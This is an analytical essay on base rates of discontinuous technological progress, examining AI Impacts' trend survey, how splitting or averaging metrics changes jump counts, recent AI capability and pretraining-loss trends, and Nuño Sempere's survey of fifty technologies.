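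The other problem, which changing the weights does not correct, is that trends may have been selected differently for each type. Grace points out that two types could jump equally often while outsiders find it easier to spot the jumps in one of them. For example, an unusually tall building is easier for outsiders to notice than an unusually good particle accelerator. People would then suggest trends of the more noticeable type mainly when they had jumped, making that type look jumpier in the survey than it is.

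### What a yearly rate assumes about time

Using a historical yearly rate as a forecast requires assuming a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of a jump is the same every year. If the yearly chance is h, the chance of at least one jump in t years is 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ. When h is 0.1 per cent, the chance is 1 per cent over ten years and 9.5 per cent over a hundred.

Of the 14 large robust jumps in the survey, 11 came after 1800. The Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BC, accounts for the other three, one in each of three trends in structure height. The 38 trends contain at most about 8,400 trend-years between 1800 and 2020, so the pooled rate since 1800 is at least 0.13 per cent a year. Before 1800, there were three jumps in nearly 400,000 trend-years, a rate of less than 0.001 per cent a year.

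Grace suggests two explanations for the cluster. Recent data are far more plentiful, and a jump needs good data to count as robust, so earlier jumps may have gone uncounted. If that is the whole explanation, the chance of a jump may always have been about what it has been since 1800. Or the cluster may be real, because progress has sped up in the last two centuries, in which case the chance has risen and could rise further. Either way, the years before 1800 are a poor guide to the next ten years, and including them makes jumps look much rarer than they have been in modern times.

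The rate has shown no obvious rise since 1800. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps of any size, seven had happened by 1960. This could be chance rather than a decline, because if each event was equally likely to fall before or after 1960, at least seven of the nine would fall before it about 9 per cent of the time. Some records also stop early, such as airspeed in 1976, which leaves fewer years to find later jumps in.

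Measuring jumps in years of progress can make them rarer after a trend speeds up. Airspeed records rose by about 16 miles per hour each year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record by more than 300. After that, they rose by about 129 a year. A century of progress was 1,600 miles per hour at the old pace and 12,900 at the new one. An aircraft that would have been a large jump in 1955 could have been an ordinary improvement ten years later.

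A jump often comes with more fast progress. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the Pyramid of Djoser, for example, the Egyptians broke the height record four more times within about a century. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) reports that Yin and Wang (2026) also found that the timing of records in scientific and technical tasks is not independent and that records build up more slowly than attempts do. A forecaster should therefore consider whether a trend has just jumped, which a constant yearly rate leaves out.

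A yearly rate is especially doubtful for AI if AI speeds up research. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) that AI is more likely than not to bring at least a century of technological progress in a decade. If jumps depend on the amount of progress rather than the number of years, the risk in such a decade would equal that of a hundred ordinary years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of a large robust jump in a given trend during that decade would be about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

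## How splitting and merging metrics changes the count

The 88 discontinuities that AI Impacts found came from 63 events, and the 14 large robust ones came from 10. The numbers differ because several of the 38 trends overlap, so a single event can cause a jump in more than one of them. All 25 extra discontinuities come from three subjects: the heights of structures (12), the sizes of ships (7), and the speed of crossing the Atlantic (6). If the researchers had divided these subjects into more or fewer metrics, they would have counted a different number of jumps in the same history.

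### Four records of tall structures

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* uses four overlapping records to track the tallest structures people have built. The broadest record includes any structure ever built on land. The freestanding record leaves out structures held up by wires, such as many radio masts. The still-standing record covers the tallest freestanding structure that existed at a given time, so it drops when that structure burns down or collapses. The buildings record covers only structures that people can live or work in, which excludes pyramids and the Eiffel Tower.

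The table gives the size of each discontinuity in years of earlier progress.

| Event | Year | Any structure | Freestanding | Still standing | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | – |
| Meidum Pyramid | 2610 BC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Beauvais Cathedral | 1569 | – | – | 138 | – |
| St Nikolai, Hamburg | 1874 | – | – | 224 | – |
| Rouen Cathedral | 1876 | – | – | 307 | – |
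| Washington Monument | 1884 | 106 | 106 | – | – |
| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 54 | – |
| Singer Building | 1908 | – | – | – | 383 |
| Metropolitan Life Tower | 1909 | – | – | – | 320 |
| Empire State Building | 1931 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| KVLY television mast | 1963 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Taipei 101 | 2004 | – | – | – | 13 |
| Burj Khalifa | 2009 | – | 32 | 35 | 90 |
| Discontinuities | | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

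The four records contain 25 discontinuities from 13 events. The Empire State Building appears in all four records, while seven events appear in just one. Taipei 101 was a jump only among buildings, because the CN Tower, which doesn't count as a building, had been taller since the 1970s. The KVLY mast in North Dakota counts only in the broadest record because wires hold it up. The broadest record and the freestanding record differ only from 1954 to 2008, when such masts were the tallest structures on land, and the two records share five of their six discontinuities.

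The same event can also produce jumps of very different sizes in different records. The Eiffel Tower was 131 metres taller than the Washington Monument, the previous holder of all three structure records. The broadest record had risen by an average of about 1.4 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC, so the researchers put the tower more than 9,000 years ahead of that trend, which AI Impacts rounds to 10,000. The record for structures still standing had fallen when several old spires came down, but between 1874 and 1884 it was rising again by about 2.2 metres a year. At that pace, a 131-metre gain would take 59 years. It took five, so the tower was 54 years early. The researchers judged the 54-year jump to be robust but not the 10,000-year jumps, because the broadest record had hardly been rising beforehand.

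A researcher who followed only some of these records would have counted as follows.

| Records followed | Discontinuities | Events | Records with a large robust jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 5 | 5 | 0 of 1 |
| Any structure | 6 | 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Any structure and freestanding | 12 | 7 | 2 of 2 |
| Any structure and buildings | 11 | 10 | 1 of 2 |
| All four | 25 | 13 | 3 of 4 |

Adding the freestanding record to the broadest one doubles the number of discontinuities but adds only one new event, the Burj Khalifa. Adding the buildings record instead adds four new events. The large robust jump in each structure record is the Pyramid of Djoser. If AI Impacts had kept buildings and only one of the three structure records, 10 of 36 trends would have had a large robust jump, or 28 per cent instead of 32. If it had kept buildings and dropped all three structure records, the share would have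 been 9 of 35, or 26 per cent.

### How much information overlapping trends carry

Four overlapping trends tell a researcher less about how often trends jump than four unrelated ones. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent trends:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trends and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between pairs of them. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If m quantities each have variance σ² and are independent, their average has variance σ²/m. If they are correlated, their errors cancel less, so the variance is σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. The effective number is the number of independent quantities whose average would have the same variance.

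Four trends with a pairwise correlation ρ of 0.9 carry as much information as 4/3.7, or about 1.1, independent trends. Adding more trends with the same correlation adds little information, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.11.

The correlation that matters here is between the jumps, because any two records that rise over the centuries will have closely correlated heights even if their jumps are unrelated. The events in the table allow a rough estimate. If each year of a record either has a discontinuity or doesn't, and discontinuities are rare, the correlation between two records is about the number of discontinuities they share divided by the square root of the product of their discontinuity counts. This is 0.83 for the broadest record and the freestanding one, which share five discontinuities, and 0.18 for the broadest record and buildings, which share only the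 Empire State Building.

The average correlation across all six pairs of height trends is about 0.5, so the four trends count as roughly 1.6 independent ones. The three structure records alone have an average correlation of 0.71 and count as about 1.2. For large robust jumps they count as exactly one, because the only such jump in each record is the Pyramid of Djoser.

This kind of overlap makes the survey's percentages less certain than they appear. The 32 per cent estimate has a confidence interval of 19 to 47 per cent, but that interval assumes the 38 trends are independent. A cautious alternative is to count each of the 21 case studies as one observation. Nine of them (43 per cent) contain a large robust jump, with a confidence interval of about 24 to 63 per cent.

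The height records suggest that splitting trends inflates the share, but merging trends raised it because the researchers had also split subjects without jumps. Four measures of syphilis and three of particle accelerators, none with a jump, become only two case studies when merged. The result also depends on where one case study ends and another begins. AI Impacts counts the Atlantic crossings of passengers, messages and military payloads as three case studies, all with large robust jumps. If these were merged into one, seven of 19 case studies, or 37 per cent, would have such a jump.

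A share of case studies also differs from a share of trends because it measures how often at least one metric in a subject jumped, and subjects with more metrics have more chances to include a jump.

### How merging records can create a jump

The three Atlantic trends supplied four of the ten events behind large robust jumps: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919 and the first intercontinental missile in 1957. The survey has no trends for the Pacific or any other ocean. Adding the same three trends for the Pacific would have meant examining its first telegraph cable and first flight, and deciding whether to count them as new events or as repeats of the Atlantic ones.

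AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* uses the same data as the passenger record until 1957, because the fastest way to get a bomb across the ocean before then was in a piloted vehicle. Two of the three trends therefore share five discontinuities, including the 1919 flight.

That flight averaged 106 knots. The previous record, set by a liner in 1909, was about 26 knots, and AI Impacts estimates that the record had risen by roughly 0.22 knots a year since 1841. At that rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. Almost ten years had passed since the liner's record, so the flight was 351 years ahead of that trend.

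Aircraft speed did not jump in 1919, however. The survey's separate trend for airspeed records contains only one discontinuity, of 19 years, in 1956. The 1919 jump appears only when a single record for crossing the ocean covers both ships and aircraft, and aircraft could not set that record until they had the range to make the crossing. A record that merges several technologies follows whichever is best at the time. If a new technology has already overtaken the old one by the time it qualifies, the record jumps by the gap between them, even if both have improved gradually.

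Grace checks this explanation against the Wright brothers' first aircraft, which had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the record liner of 1909. If the aircraft could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The trend in record crossing speeds would then have changed slope when aircraft took over, with no substantial jump at that point.

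A bend in the trend can still produce discontinuities later if the records are far enough apart. Before 1956, airspeed records rose by about 16 miles per hour (14 knots) a year, as much as liners gained in 63 years. After one year without a new record, the next one would therefore have looked like a 60-year discontinuity measured against the liner trend, at least until the researchers adopted the faster pace as the new trend.

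The 1957 missile raised the speed record for military payloads from 288 knots to perhaps 10,000, a jump equal to around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts is unsure of the missile's speed, but any missile fast enough to cross the Atlantic would have been more than a century ahead of the trend.

As Grace points out, rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, so a forecaster who tracked rockets separately could have predicted a jump in the crossing record once rockets reached the speed needed for intercontinental range. Similarly, pellets sent into space in 1957 were 35 years ahead of the altitude trend for all objects, but they would have been less surprising to someone extrapolating from liquid-fuelled rockets alone.

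These cases count against the idea that narrow trends, such as those for one brand of scooter, are always jumpier than broad ones. Grace shares that intuition to some extent but isn't sure it makes sense, because a smooth narrow trend can suddenly overtake a broader one.

Merging by record can also hide jumps. The Singer Building and the Metropolitan Life Tower were each more than 300 years ahead of the trend for buildings, but neither was as tall as the Eiffel Tower, so neither set a record for structures. Whether a broader record contains more or fewer jumps depends on whether the sudden advances happen in the leading technology, in one behind it, or in one that has just begun to qualify for the category.

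### How averaging hides jumps

Unlike a record, an index that gives equal weight to several parts moves whenever any part moves, but only by a fraction of that part's change.

Suppose an index has ten independent parts, each with a 5 per cent chance of jumping in a given year. The chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. But a jump in one part moves the index by only a tenth as much. If every part normally gains one point a year and one part suddenly gains an extra 100, that part is 100 years ahead of its trend. The index gains an extra ten points, which puts it ten years ahead, just enough to qualify as a discontinuity.

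If every jump is that size, the index can get a full century ahead in one year only if all ten parts jump that year. The chance of that is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. A researcher could therefore report a 5 per cent chance of a large jump for each part, a 40 per cent chance that some part makes one, and practically no chance of one in the index, all for the same technology.

If the parts instead have a common cause, such as one discovery that improves all ten, they jump together, and the index has a 5 per cent chance of a full-sized jump. A smooth average over many separate techniques is therefore weak evidence about an advance that would improve all of them.

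### Single tasks and broad scores in AI

AI progress shows the same contrast between parts and averages. Shah and colleagues, whose safety plan assumes gradual progress, summarised studies from 2022 to 2024 in which AI models abruptly became able to do particular tasks as they grew, while scores averaged over many tasks rose smoothly. Those models are now several generations old, but averaging can produce this pattern in any generation.

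Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it completes the task 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. Modest gains on single steps therefore look like a sudden jump in ability when only finished tasks are measured.

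Now suppose a test contains 200 such tasks, and the model masters them at different times over several years. It goes from failing to passing each task fairly suddenly, but each success raises the average score by only half a percentage point. Treating each task as a separate trend gives 200 trends that all have a jump, while treating the average score as the trend gives one trend with no jump.

Averages over many tasks can also move suddenly, depending on the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human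 time. Tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a slight improvement in a model can move its time horizon through most of this range at once. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the time horizon by ten.

Broad measures of AI also disagree about when progress changed pace. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, called a capabilities index. It reports that the index began rising faster at roughly the time AI companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

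Epoch AI compared four broad measures and found that progress sped up on three of them. The fourth, an index built from a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no speedup, and a single straight line fitted its whole history best. Epoch AI suggests that the difference may come from the test's unusual restrictions, since models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions.

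Measures that test many of the same models on similar skills are not independent, so agreement among three out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the three that sped up had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, they would count as about 1.07 independent measures. The fourth measure, which stayed smooth, might then deserve almost as much weight as the other three together, at least for someone interested in AI abilities in general and not only the ones that developers train hardest.

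The capabilities index of the best available model is also a record merged across companies, so it can show a change that happened at only one of them. In a later comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the speed-up of 2024 happened at OpenAI, whose models started improving about twice as fast, overtook the others and set the industry record. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this reading, two companies each sped up once and the lead passed from one to the other, so the two doublings do not amount to a fourfold speed-up in the industry record.

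The clearest recent change in a single broad measure is in pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

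This is a change of slope, not a jump. A year at the new pace brings about as much progress as seven at the old one, so the models gain about six years on the old trend every year. They would be ten years ahead after about 20 months, in the autumn of 2027. That date is sensitive to the fitted lines. METR gives a range of four to ten times for the speed-up, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology news site. That range puts the ten-year mark anywhere between spring 2027 and summer 2029.

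The change might even come partly from the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units.

Even if the change is entirely real, it did not appear in every metric. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in an index of its own or in Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR staff suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which can raise test scores with almost no change in loss.

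The reverse happened earlier. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models became far more capable in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage.

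A survey using the capabilities index would therefore date the change in AI progress to 2024, while one using OpenAI's loss would date it to 2026. Researchers using both would find two changes and have to decide whether AI had sped up twice or two parts of AI development had each sped up once.

The loss figures may also follow the same pattern as the 1919 flight. In a comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) proposes that OpenAI had struggled for about two years to make its pretraining runs larger, and that when it solved the problem, around March 2026, two years of ordinary research improvements reached its models at once. If that is right, the methods improved gradually but could not affect the loss until a large run worked, much as faster aircraft had to wait for longer range.

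### What counting events fixes

Counting events avoids the duplicates that arise from counting jumps. If someone replaced the four height records with forty, the Pyramid of Djoser would still be one event. Grace therefore prefers the number of events as an absolute count.

Counting related jumps as one event leaves open what to divide by. Ten events in 38 trends is 0.26 events per trend. If the researchers had included a near copy of every trend, they would still have counted ten events, but in 76 trends, so the rate would have halved. The share of trends with a jump would have stayed at 32 per cent. Dividing events by trends is therefore more sensitive to duplicates than dividing jumps by trends, unless the researchers also merge duplicate trends in the denominator.

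Splitting a metric does not change the number of years over which jumps are counted. Nine of the ten large robust jumps happened after 1800, or about one every 24 years. But this rate rises as researchers examine more subjects. The ten jumps came from a list of 38 trends, and a list of 380 would almost certainly contain more.

The number of events also depends on the choice of metrics, because an event counts as large if it makes a large jump in at least one of them. Without the buildings record, the Singer Building and Taipei 101 would not be events at all. Adding metrics might turn some smaller events into large ones, but it would not remove any large ones.

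Researchers also have to decide where one event ends and the next begins. AI Impacts counts the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 as two events. The first worked for only about a month, so a researcher could equally count both as one effort to connect the continents by wire, which would leave nine large robust events instead of ten. A researcher could also merge three of the 63 events that are superconductors from the same family of materials, all discovered within about two years.

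Separate events are not always independent either. The *Great Eastern*, which made the jump in ship size, later laid the 1866 cable. Grace doubts that one jump caused the other, but she wonders whether the period was unusually good for ambitious individuals to carry out expensive projects. If so, both jumps partly reflect the same favourable conditions.

For AI, the choice between counting trends and counting events depends on what is being forecast. In the ten-part example, the chance that one particular ability will jump is the rate per trend, 5 per cent, while the chance that at least one of the ten will jump is 40 per cent. With twenty independent abilities the latter would be 64 per cent, so forecasting whether any ability will jump also requires knowing how many distinct abilities there are.

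## Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

In 2020 Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in AI Impacts' survey by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that progress in 12 of them (24 per cent) had made a big jump at some point. The Wikipedia editors were probably not thinking about jumps when they chose what to list, so his sample is a better guide to technologies in general than AI Impacts' sample, although his judgements about each technology are much rougher.

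### How he judged each technology

Sempere read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and then judged whether there had been a discontinuity and, if so, whether it was big, medium or small.

| Discontinuity? | Big | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Maybe | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Probably not | – | – | – | 18 |
| All | 12 | 9 | 11 | 50 |

He set no threshold in years of progress because he wanted a rate for all discontinuities, not only those with good data. As a result, "big" covers different kinds of change. In the spreadsheet behind the survey, *Added techprior database* (2020), aluminium counts because new processes made it cheap, and the automobile because Henry Ford sped up production. Polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA, counts because the technology itself was new. Radar counts because it developed extremely fast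 during the Second World War. But radar improved through successive versions, so a researcher with good data might have found a steeper trend and no jump.

Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them, and he suggested pooling the judgements of several people. He may also have missed some, because somebody who reads a short history of an unfamiliar field will mostly notice the jumps it mentions. He wrote in his notes that he knew little about chromatography (a way of separating chemical mixtures) or bladed weapons, and that he was particularly unsure about oscilloscopes. He marked all three "probably not", but added that any of several advances in chromatography or oscilloscopes could have been a jump.

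Some of Sempere's explanations were also shaky. He attributed the jump in printing to Europeans applying a Chinese technique to a much simpler alphabet. A commenter objected that European printers had almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, and that Gutenberg's main innovation, a way of mass-producing metal type, had no Chinese precedent. Sempere accepted that this explanation was probably wrong, but that doesn't affect whether the jump occurred.

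### From 24 per cent to 8 per cent

AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump is stricter than Sempere's test for a big one. To compare the two surveys, Sempere assumed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would pass the stricter test, in line with AI Impacts' 32 per cent. That leaves four of the fifty technologies, or 8 per cent, which he rounds to about 10 per cent.

The AI Impacts researcher who described the group's five-stage filter thought the two surveys were roughly complementary. Sempere had estimated the share of all technologies that look like strong candidates for a jump, and AI Impacts had estimated the share of strong candidates that turn out to have a large robust one. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the share of all technologies with a large robust jump.

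The researcher then checked the one-third assumption against eight technologies that both surveys covered. Sempere had marked seven as big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Without the doubtful case, the share is three out of seven, or 43 per cent, which suggests that a third is too low. Sempere replied that the sample was too small to show this. If the true share were 32 per cent, the chance of finding jumps in exactly three of eight technologies would be 27 per cent.

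He was right about the sample size. Three out of seven is compatible with a true share of about 16 to 75 per cent, so between two and nine of his 12 big jumps might be large and robust. That would be 4 to 18 per cent of the fifty technologies.

However, another reason to prefer the higher fraction is that Sempere's entries are whole subjects, such as aviation, so they resemble AI Impacts' case studies more than its single trends. The share of case studies with a large robust jump was also 43 per cent. Using 43 per cent instead of a third gives about five technologies in fifty, or 10 per cent.

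Both calculations assume that none of the 38 technologies classified as having no big jump had a large robust one. The overlap includes only one of the 38, so it is hardly a test of this assumption. If one in twenty of them had such a jump by AI Impacts' methods, the share would rise by about four percentage points.

### What the list still selects for

A technology gets onto the list only if somebody thought its history worth writing about. People are probably more likely to write about technologies that changed the world, and a big jump is one way for a technology to do that. If a big jump made a technology twice as likely to be on the list (a selection factor of 2), the true share of technologies with big jumps would be 14 per cent instead of 24.

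The list also includes inventions that are not celebrated, such as condoms, hearing aids, roller coasters and portable gas stoves. It even includes perpetual motion machines, which cannot work and so could never have shown a jump. This suggests that the selection is much weaker than in a survey that asks people for examples of sudden progress.

Sempere expected some bias from which technologies Wikipedia's editors happened to think of and from their focus on the English-speaking world. In a note beside the entry for wind power, he also mentioned a bias against old technologies with unclear descriptions, by which he meant non-European ones. This could lower his estimate of how often large jumps occur if the articles he read barely covered jumps in those technologies.

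Some entries on the list also overlap. Rockets and spaceflight are listed separately, and each has a big jump. Radio and transistors also have one each, even though Sempere dates radio's jump to when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and made radios cheap. Merging each pair would leave 10 technologies with big jumps out of 48, or 21 per cent. Merging automobiles, diesel cars, motorcycles and internal combustion engines into one entry as well would leave 10 out of 45, or 22 per cent. The overlaps hardly change the share in this list because they occur both among technologies with jumps and among those without.

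Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the list were a random sample and every judgement were correct, 12 out of 50 would be compatible with a true share of about 14 to 37 per cent.

### Waiting times and yearly rates

Sempere also estimated how likely a jump is in any one year. He had recorded when people first mentioned each technology while trying to date every stage of its development, an effort he abandoned as unfruitful. He used the dates of first mention as the starting point for measuring how long each technology took to make its first big jump. The results are in a later version of the spreadsheet, *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (2020).

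| Technology | First big jump | Years since first mention | Years since 1750 or later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | 1450 | 2,450 | – |
| Petroleum | 1850 | 3,850 | 100 |
| Aluminium | 1886 | 2,386 | 136 |
| Rockets | 1888 | 919 | 138 |
| Aviation | 1902 | 2,532 | 152 |
| Automobile | 1913 | 241 | 163 |
| Radar | 1934 | 47 | 47 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 31 | 31 |
| Spaceflight | 1957 | 92 | 92 |
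| Radio | 1957 | 65 | 65 |
| Transistors | 1957 | 32 | 32 |
| PCR | 1984 | 13 | 13 |
| Average | | 1,055 | 88 |

If the chance of a jump is the same every year, the yearly rate is one divided by the average wait, so an average of 1,055 years gives about 0.1 per cent a year. Sempere says this is very close to AI Impacts' figure, but the match is largely a coincidence because AI Impacts averaged the rates of many trends, including ones that never jumped, while Sempere averaged the waits of technologies that did.

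Sempere's 0.1 per cent depends mostly on a few ancient starting dates. Petroleum, aviation, printing and aluminium account for 89 per cent of the years in the third column. He starts petroleum in 2000 BC, when people used it as asphalt, and aviation in 630 BC. For newer technologies, the first mention can come from a work of fiction, as with spaceflight in 1865 and nuclear weapons in 1914.

Sempere thought 0.1 per cent was misleading for modern times, because his list has no big jump between 1450 and 1850. He therefore counted from 1750, which he took as the start of the Industrial Revolution, or from the first mention of the technology if that came later. This excludes printing, which had already jumped by then. The other 11 waits average 88 years, which gives about 1 per cent a year.

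Starting in 1800 instead of 1750 would shorten five of the 11 waits by 50 years each, reduce the average to 65 years and raise the rate to 1.5 per cent. The waits also depend on which jump is counted. Sempere mentions that radio may have jumped earlier, with Marconi's work on wireless communication, which would cut its wait from 65 years to about ten.

There is a more serious problem with using 1 per cent as the rate for any technology, which is that all 11 waits come from technologies that jumped. It is like estimating the yearly risk of a house fire from the ages of houses that burned down, without counting the houses still standing. The years that other technologies went without a jump belong in the denominator as well:

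yearly rate = number of first big jumps / total years spent waiting for one

The 11 technologies went a total of 969 years before their big jumps. If we assume that each of the 38 technologies without a big jump went 150 years without one, the rate falls to 11 jumps in 6,669 years, or about 0.16 per cent a year. Sempere's starting dates allow a better estimate. From 1750, or from their start if it was later, to 2020, the 38 technologies went about 225 years on average without a big jump, which lowers the rate a little further.

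| Technologies counted | Big jumps | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 11 that jumped | 11 | 969 | 1.1% |
| Plus 38 others, assuming 150 years each | 11 | 6,669 | 0.16% |
| Plus 38 others, using Sempere's dates | 11 | 9,529 | 0.12% |

Including the other technologies therefore makes the rate seven to ten times lower. If only a third of the big jumps are large and robust, their rate is about 0.04 per cent a year.

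Sempere knew that his 1 per cent applied only to technologies that jump at some point. To get a rate for any technology, he multiplied it by the roughly 10 per cent chance that a technology ever makes a large robust jump, which gives 0.1 per cent a year. That is right for a technology at the start of its history, but the rate should fall as the years go by without a jump, because the technology looks more and more like one of those that never jump. After 60 years, about 55 per cent of the technologies that will eventually jump would still be waiting, along with all of those that never will. The chance that a technology still waiting is one that will jump is then

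(0.10 × 0.55) / (0.10 × 0.55 + 0.90) ≈ 6%

and its yearly rate is about 0.06 per cent.

All these figures assume that the chance of a jump stays constant for technologies that eventually have one. Sempere doubted this, and thought there might be a minimum wait after an invention, or that the rate might differ between the inventor's generation and later ones. Eleven waits, ranging from 13 to 163 years, are too few to show whether he is right.

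### Broad fields and narrow ones

The AI Impacts researcher's main objection was that the entries differ greatly in breadth. For example, robotics includes many technologies, while condoms are more or less a single technology. Even if jumps are very rare in single technologies, most broad fields might contain at least one jump, so a rate per field would greatly overstate the rate per technology.

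The effect could be large. If a field consists of ten independent technologies, a 24 per cent chance of at least one big jump in the field requires only a 2.7 per cent chance for each technology.

Sempere tested the objection by dividing his list into 21 broad entries and 29 narrower ones. He counted an entry as broad if it had more than one broad subcategory and felt broad to him.

| Size of jump | Broad entries (21) | Narrower entries (29) |
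|---|---|---|
| Big | 5 (24%) | 7 (24%) |
| Medium | 6 (29%) | 3 (10%) |
| Small | 3 (14%) | 8 (28%) |
| None | 7 (33%) | 11 (38%) |

Big jumps were equally common in broad fields and narrower entries, contrary to the objection. Medium jumps were almost three times as common in broad fields, which Sempere accepted as some support for the objection. In this split he marked the diesel car as big and the transistor as medium, the reverse of his main table, but both are narrower entries, so the totals don't change.

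The comparison can't rule out a substantial effect of breadth. If each broad field contained twice as many technologies as a narrower one, its chance of a big jump would be 42 per cent instead of 24. There would still be about a 7 per cent chance that five or fewer of the 21 broad fields had a big jump. The result also depends on which fields are counted as broad. Radio and rockets are arguably as broad as aluminium, and moving them to the broad group would change the shares with a big jump to 30 per cent of broad fields and 19 per cent of narrower ones.

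Sempere added that the effects of a field's breadth may cancel out. A broad field offers more places for a jump to happen and may attract more money and talent, but a jump in one part of it advances the whole field less. He suggested that a 1 per cent improvement is probably easier to achieve in candle making than in aviation.

The rate for broad fields may be the right one for forecasting AI anyway. The AI Impacts researcher found it plausible to treat AI as a broad field, since the jumps Sempere flagged mostly changed a whole field. But the researcher pointed out that only some jumps within AI would matter for safety. A jump in predicting geopolitics could be worrying, for example, while one in diagnosing cancer seems harmless.

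### Using the rate for human-level AI

Sempere's estimate for AI was well above his base rate. He guessed a 30 per cent chance that AI would make a large robust jump at some point, with a yearly chance of 2 per cent if it did, but said he had not reached these numbers in a principled way. One reason he gave for the higher estimate was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump. Commenters replied that GPT-3 had continued an existing trend in how well language models predict text.

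In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, published a discussion about forecasting technology in which participants repeatedly mentioned a figure of 5 per cent. Sempere commented that his base rate of 24 per cent was much higher. *miri conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the discussion, gives the reply by Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan. Shah found 24 per cent reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but thought a much lower figure appropriate for AI.

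His main reason was that the dispute is about a jump at one particular moment, when AI first reaches roughly human level. A 24 per cent chance of a jump over the whole history of a field is compatible with a 5 per cent chance in one part of it. If a jump is equally likely at any point in that history, a part with a 5 per cent chance would make up about a fifth of it.

Shah had other reasons to go lower. Researchers had already worked on AI for about sixty years, so they had probably made most of the easy discoveries. Nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump, whereas the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight were perhaps predictable from the physics, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. The jump under discussion also seemed far larger than Sempere's big ones. For these reasons, he would have gone well below 5 per cent if he had ignored the possibility that his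 whole way of thinking was mistaken.

He also went through the 12 big jumps one by one, while warning that he knew little about most of the fields:

- **Printing, rockets and aluminium.** Shah accepted printing as a jump, thought aluminium probably was one that bore on AI, and wanted to see numbers for rockets. He suspected that printing had jumped partly because few people were trying to improve it.
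- **Nuclear weapons and spaceflight.** He agreed that these were jumps from nothing to something, made possible by physics and by enormous effort.
- **Aviation and PCR.** These also seemed to go from nothing to something, but with few people working on the problem beforehand. He expected single AI abilities, such as arithmetic, to appear in this way and thought that such cases mattered little to the dispute.
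- **Petroleum and automobiles.** The amount of petroleum people use can jump whenever it replaces something worse. Shah would rather have known whether people suddenly became better at heating their homes or travelling long distances. He also assumed that hardly anybody had yet tried to speed up car production when Ford did so.
- **Radar, radio and transistors.** He thought these were compatible with continuous progress. Radar improved quickly because governments put more effort into it, and radio through frequent innovations. The MOSFET, the type of transistor that Sempere counted as a jump, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival.

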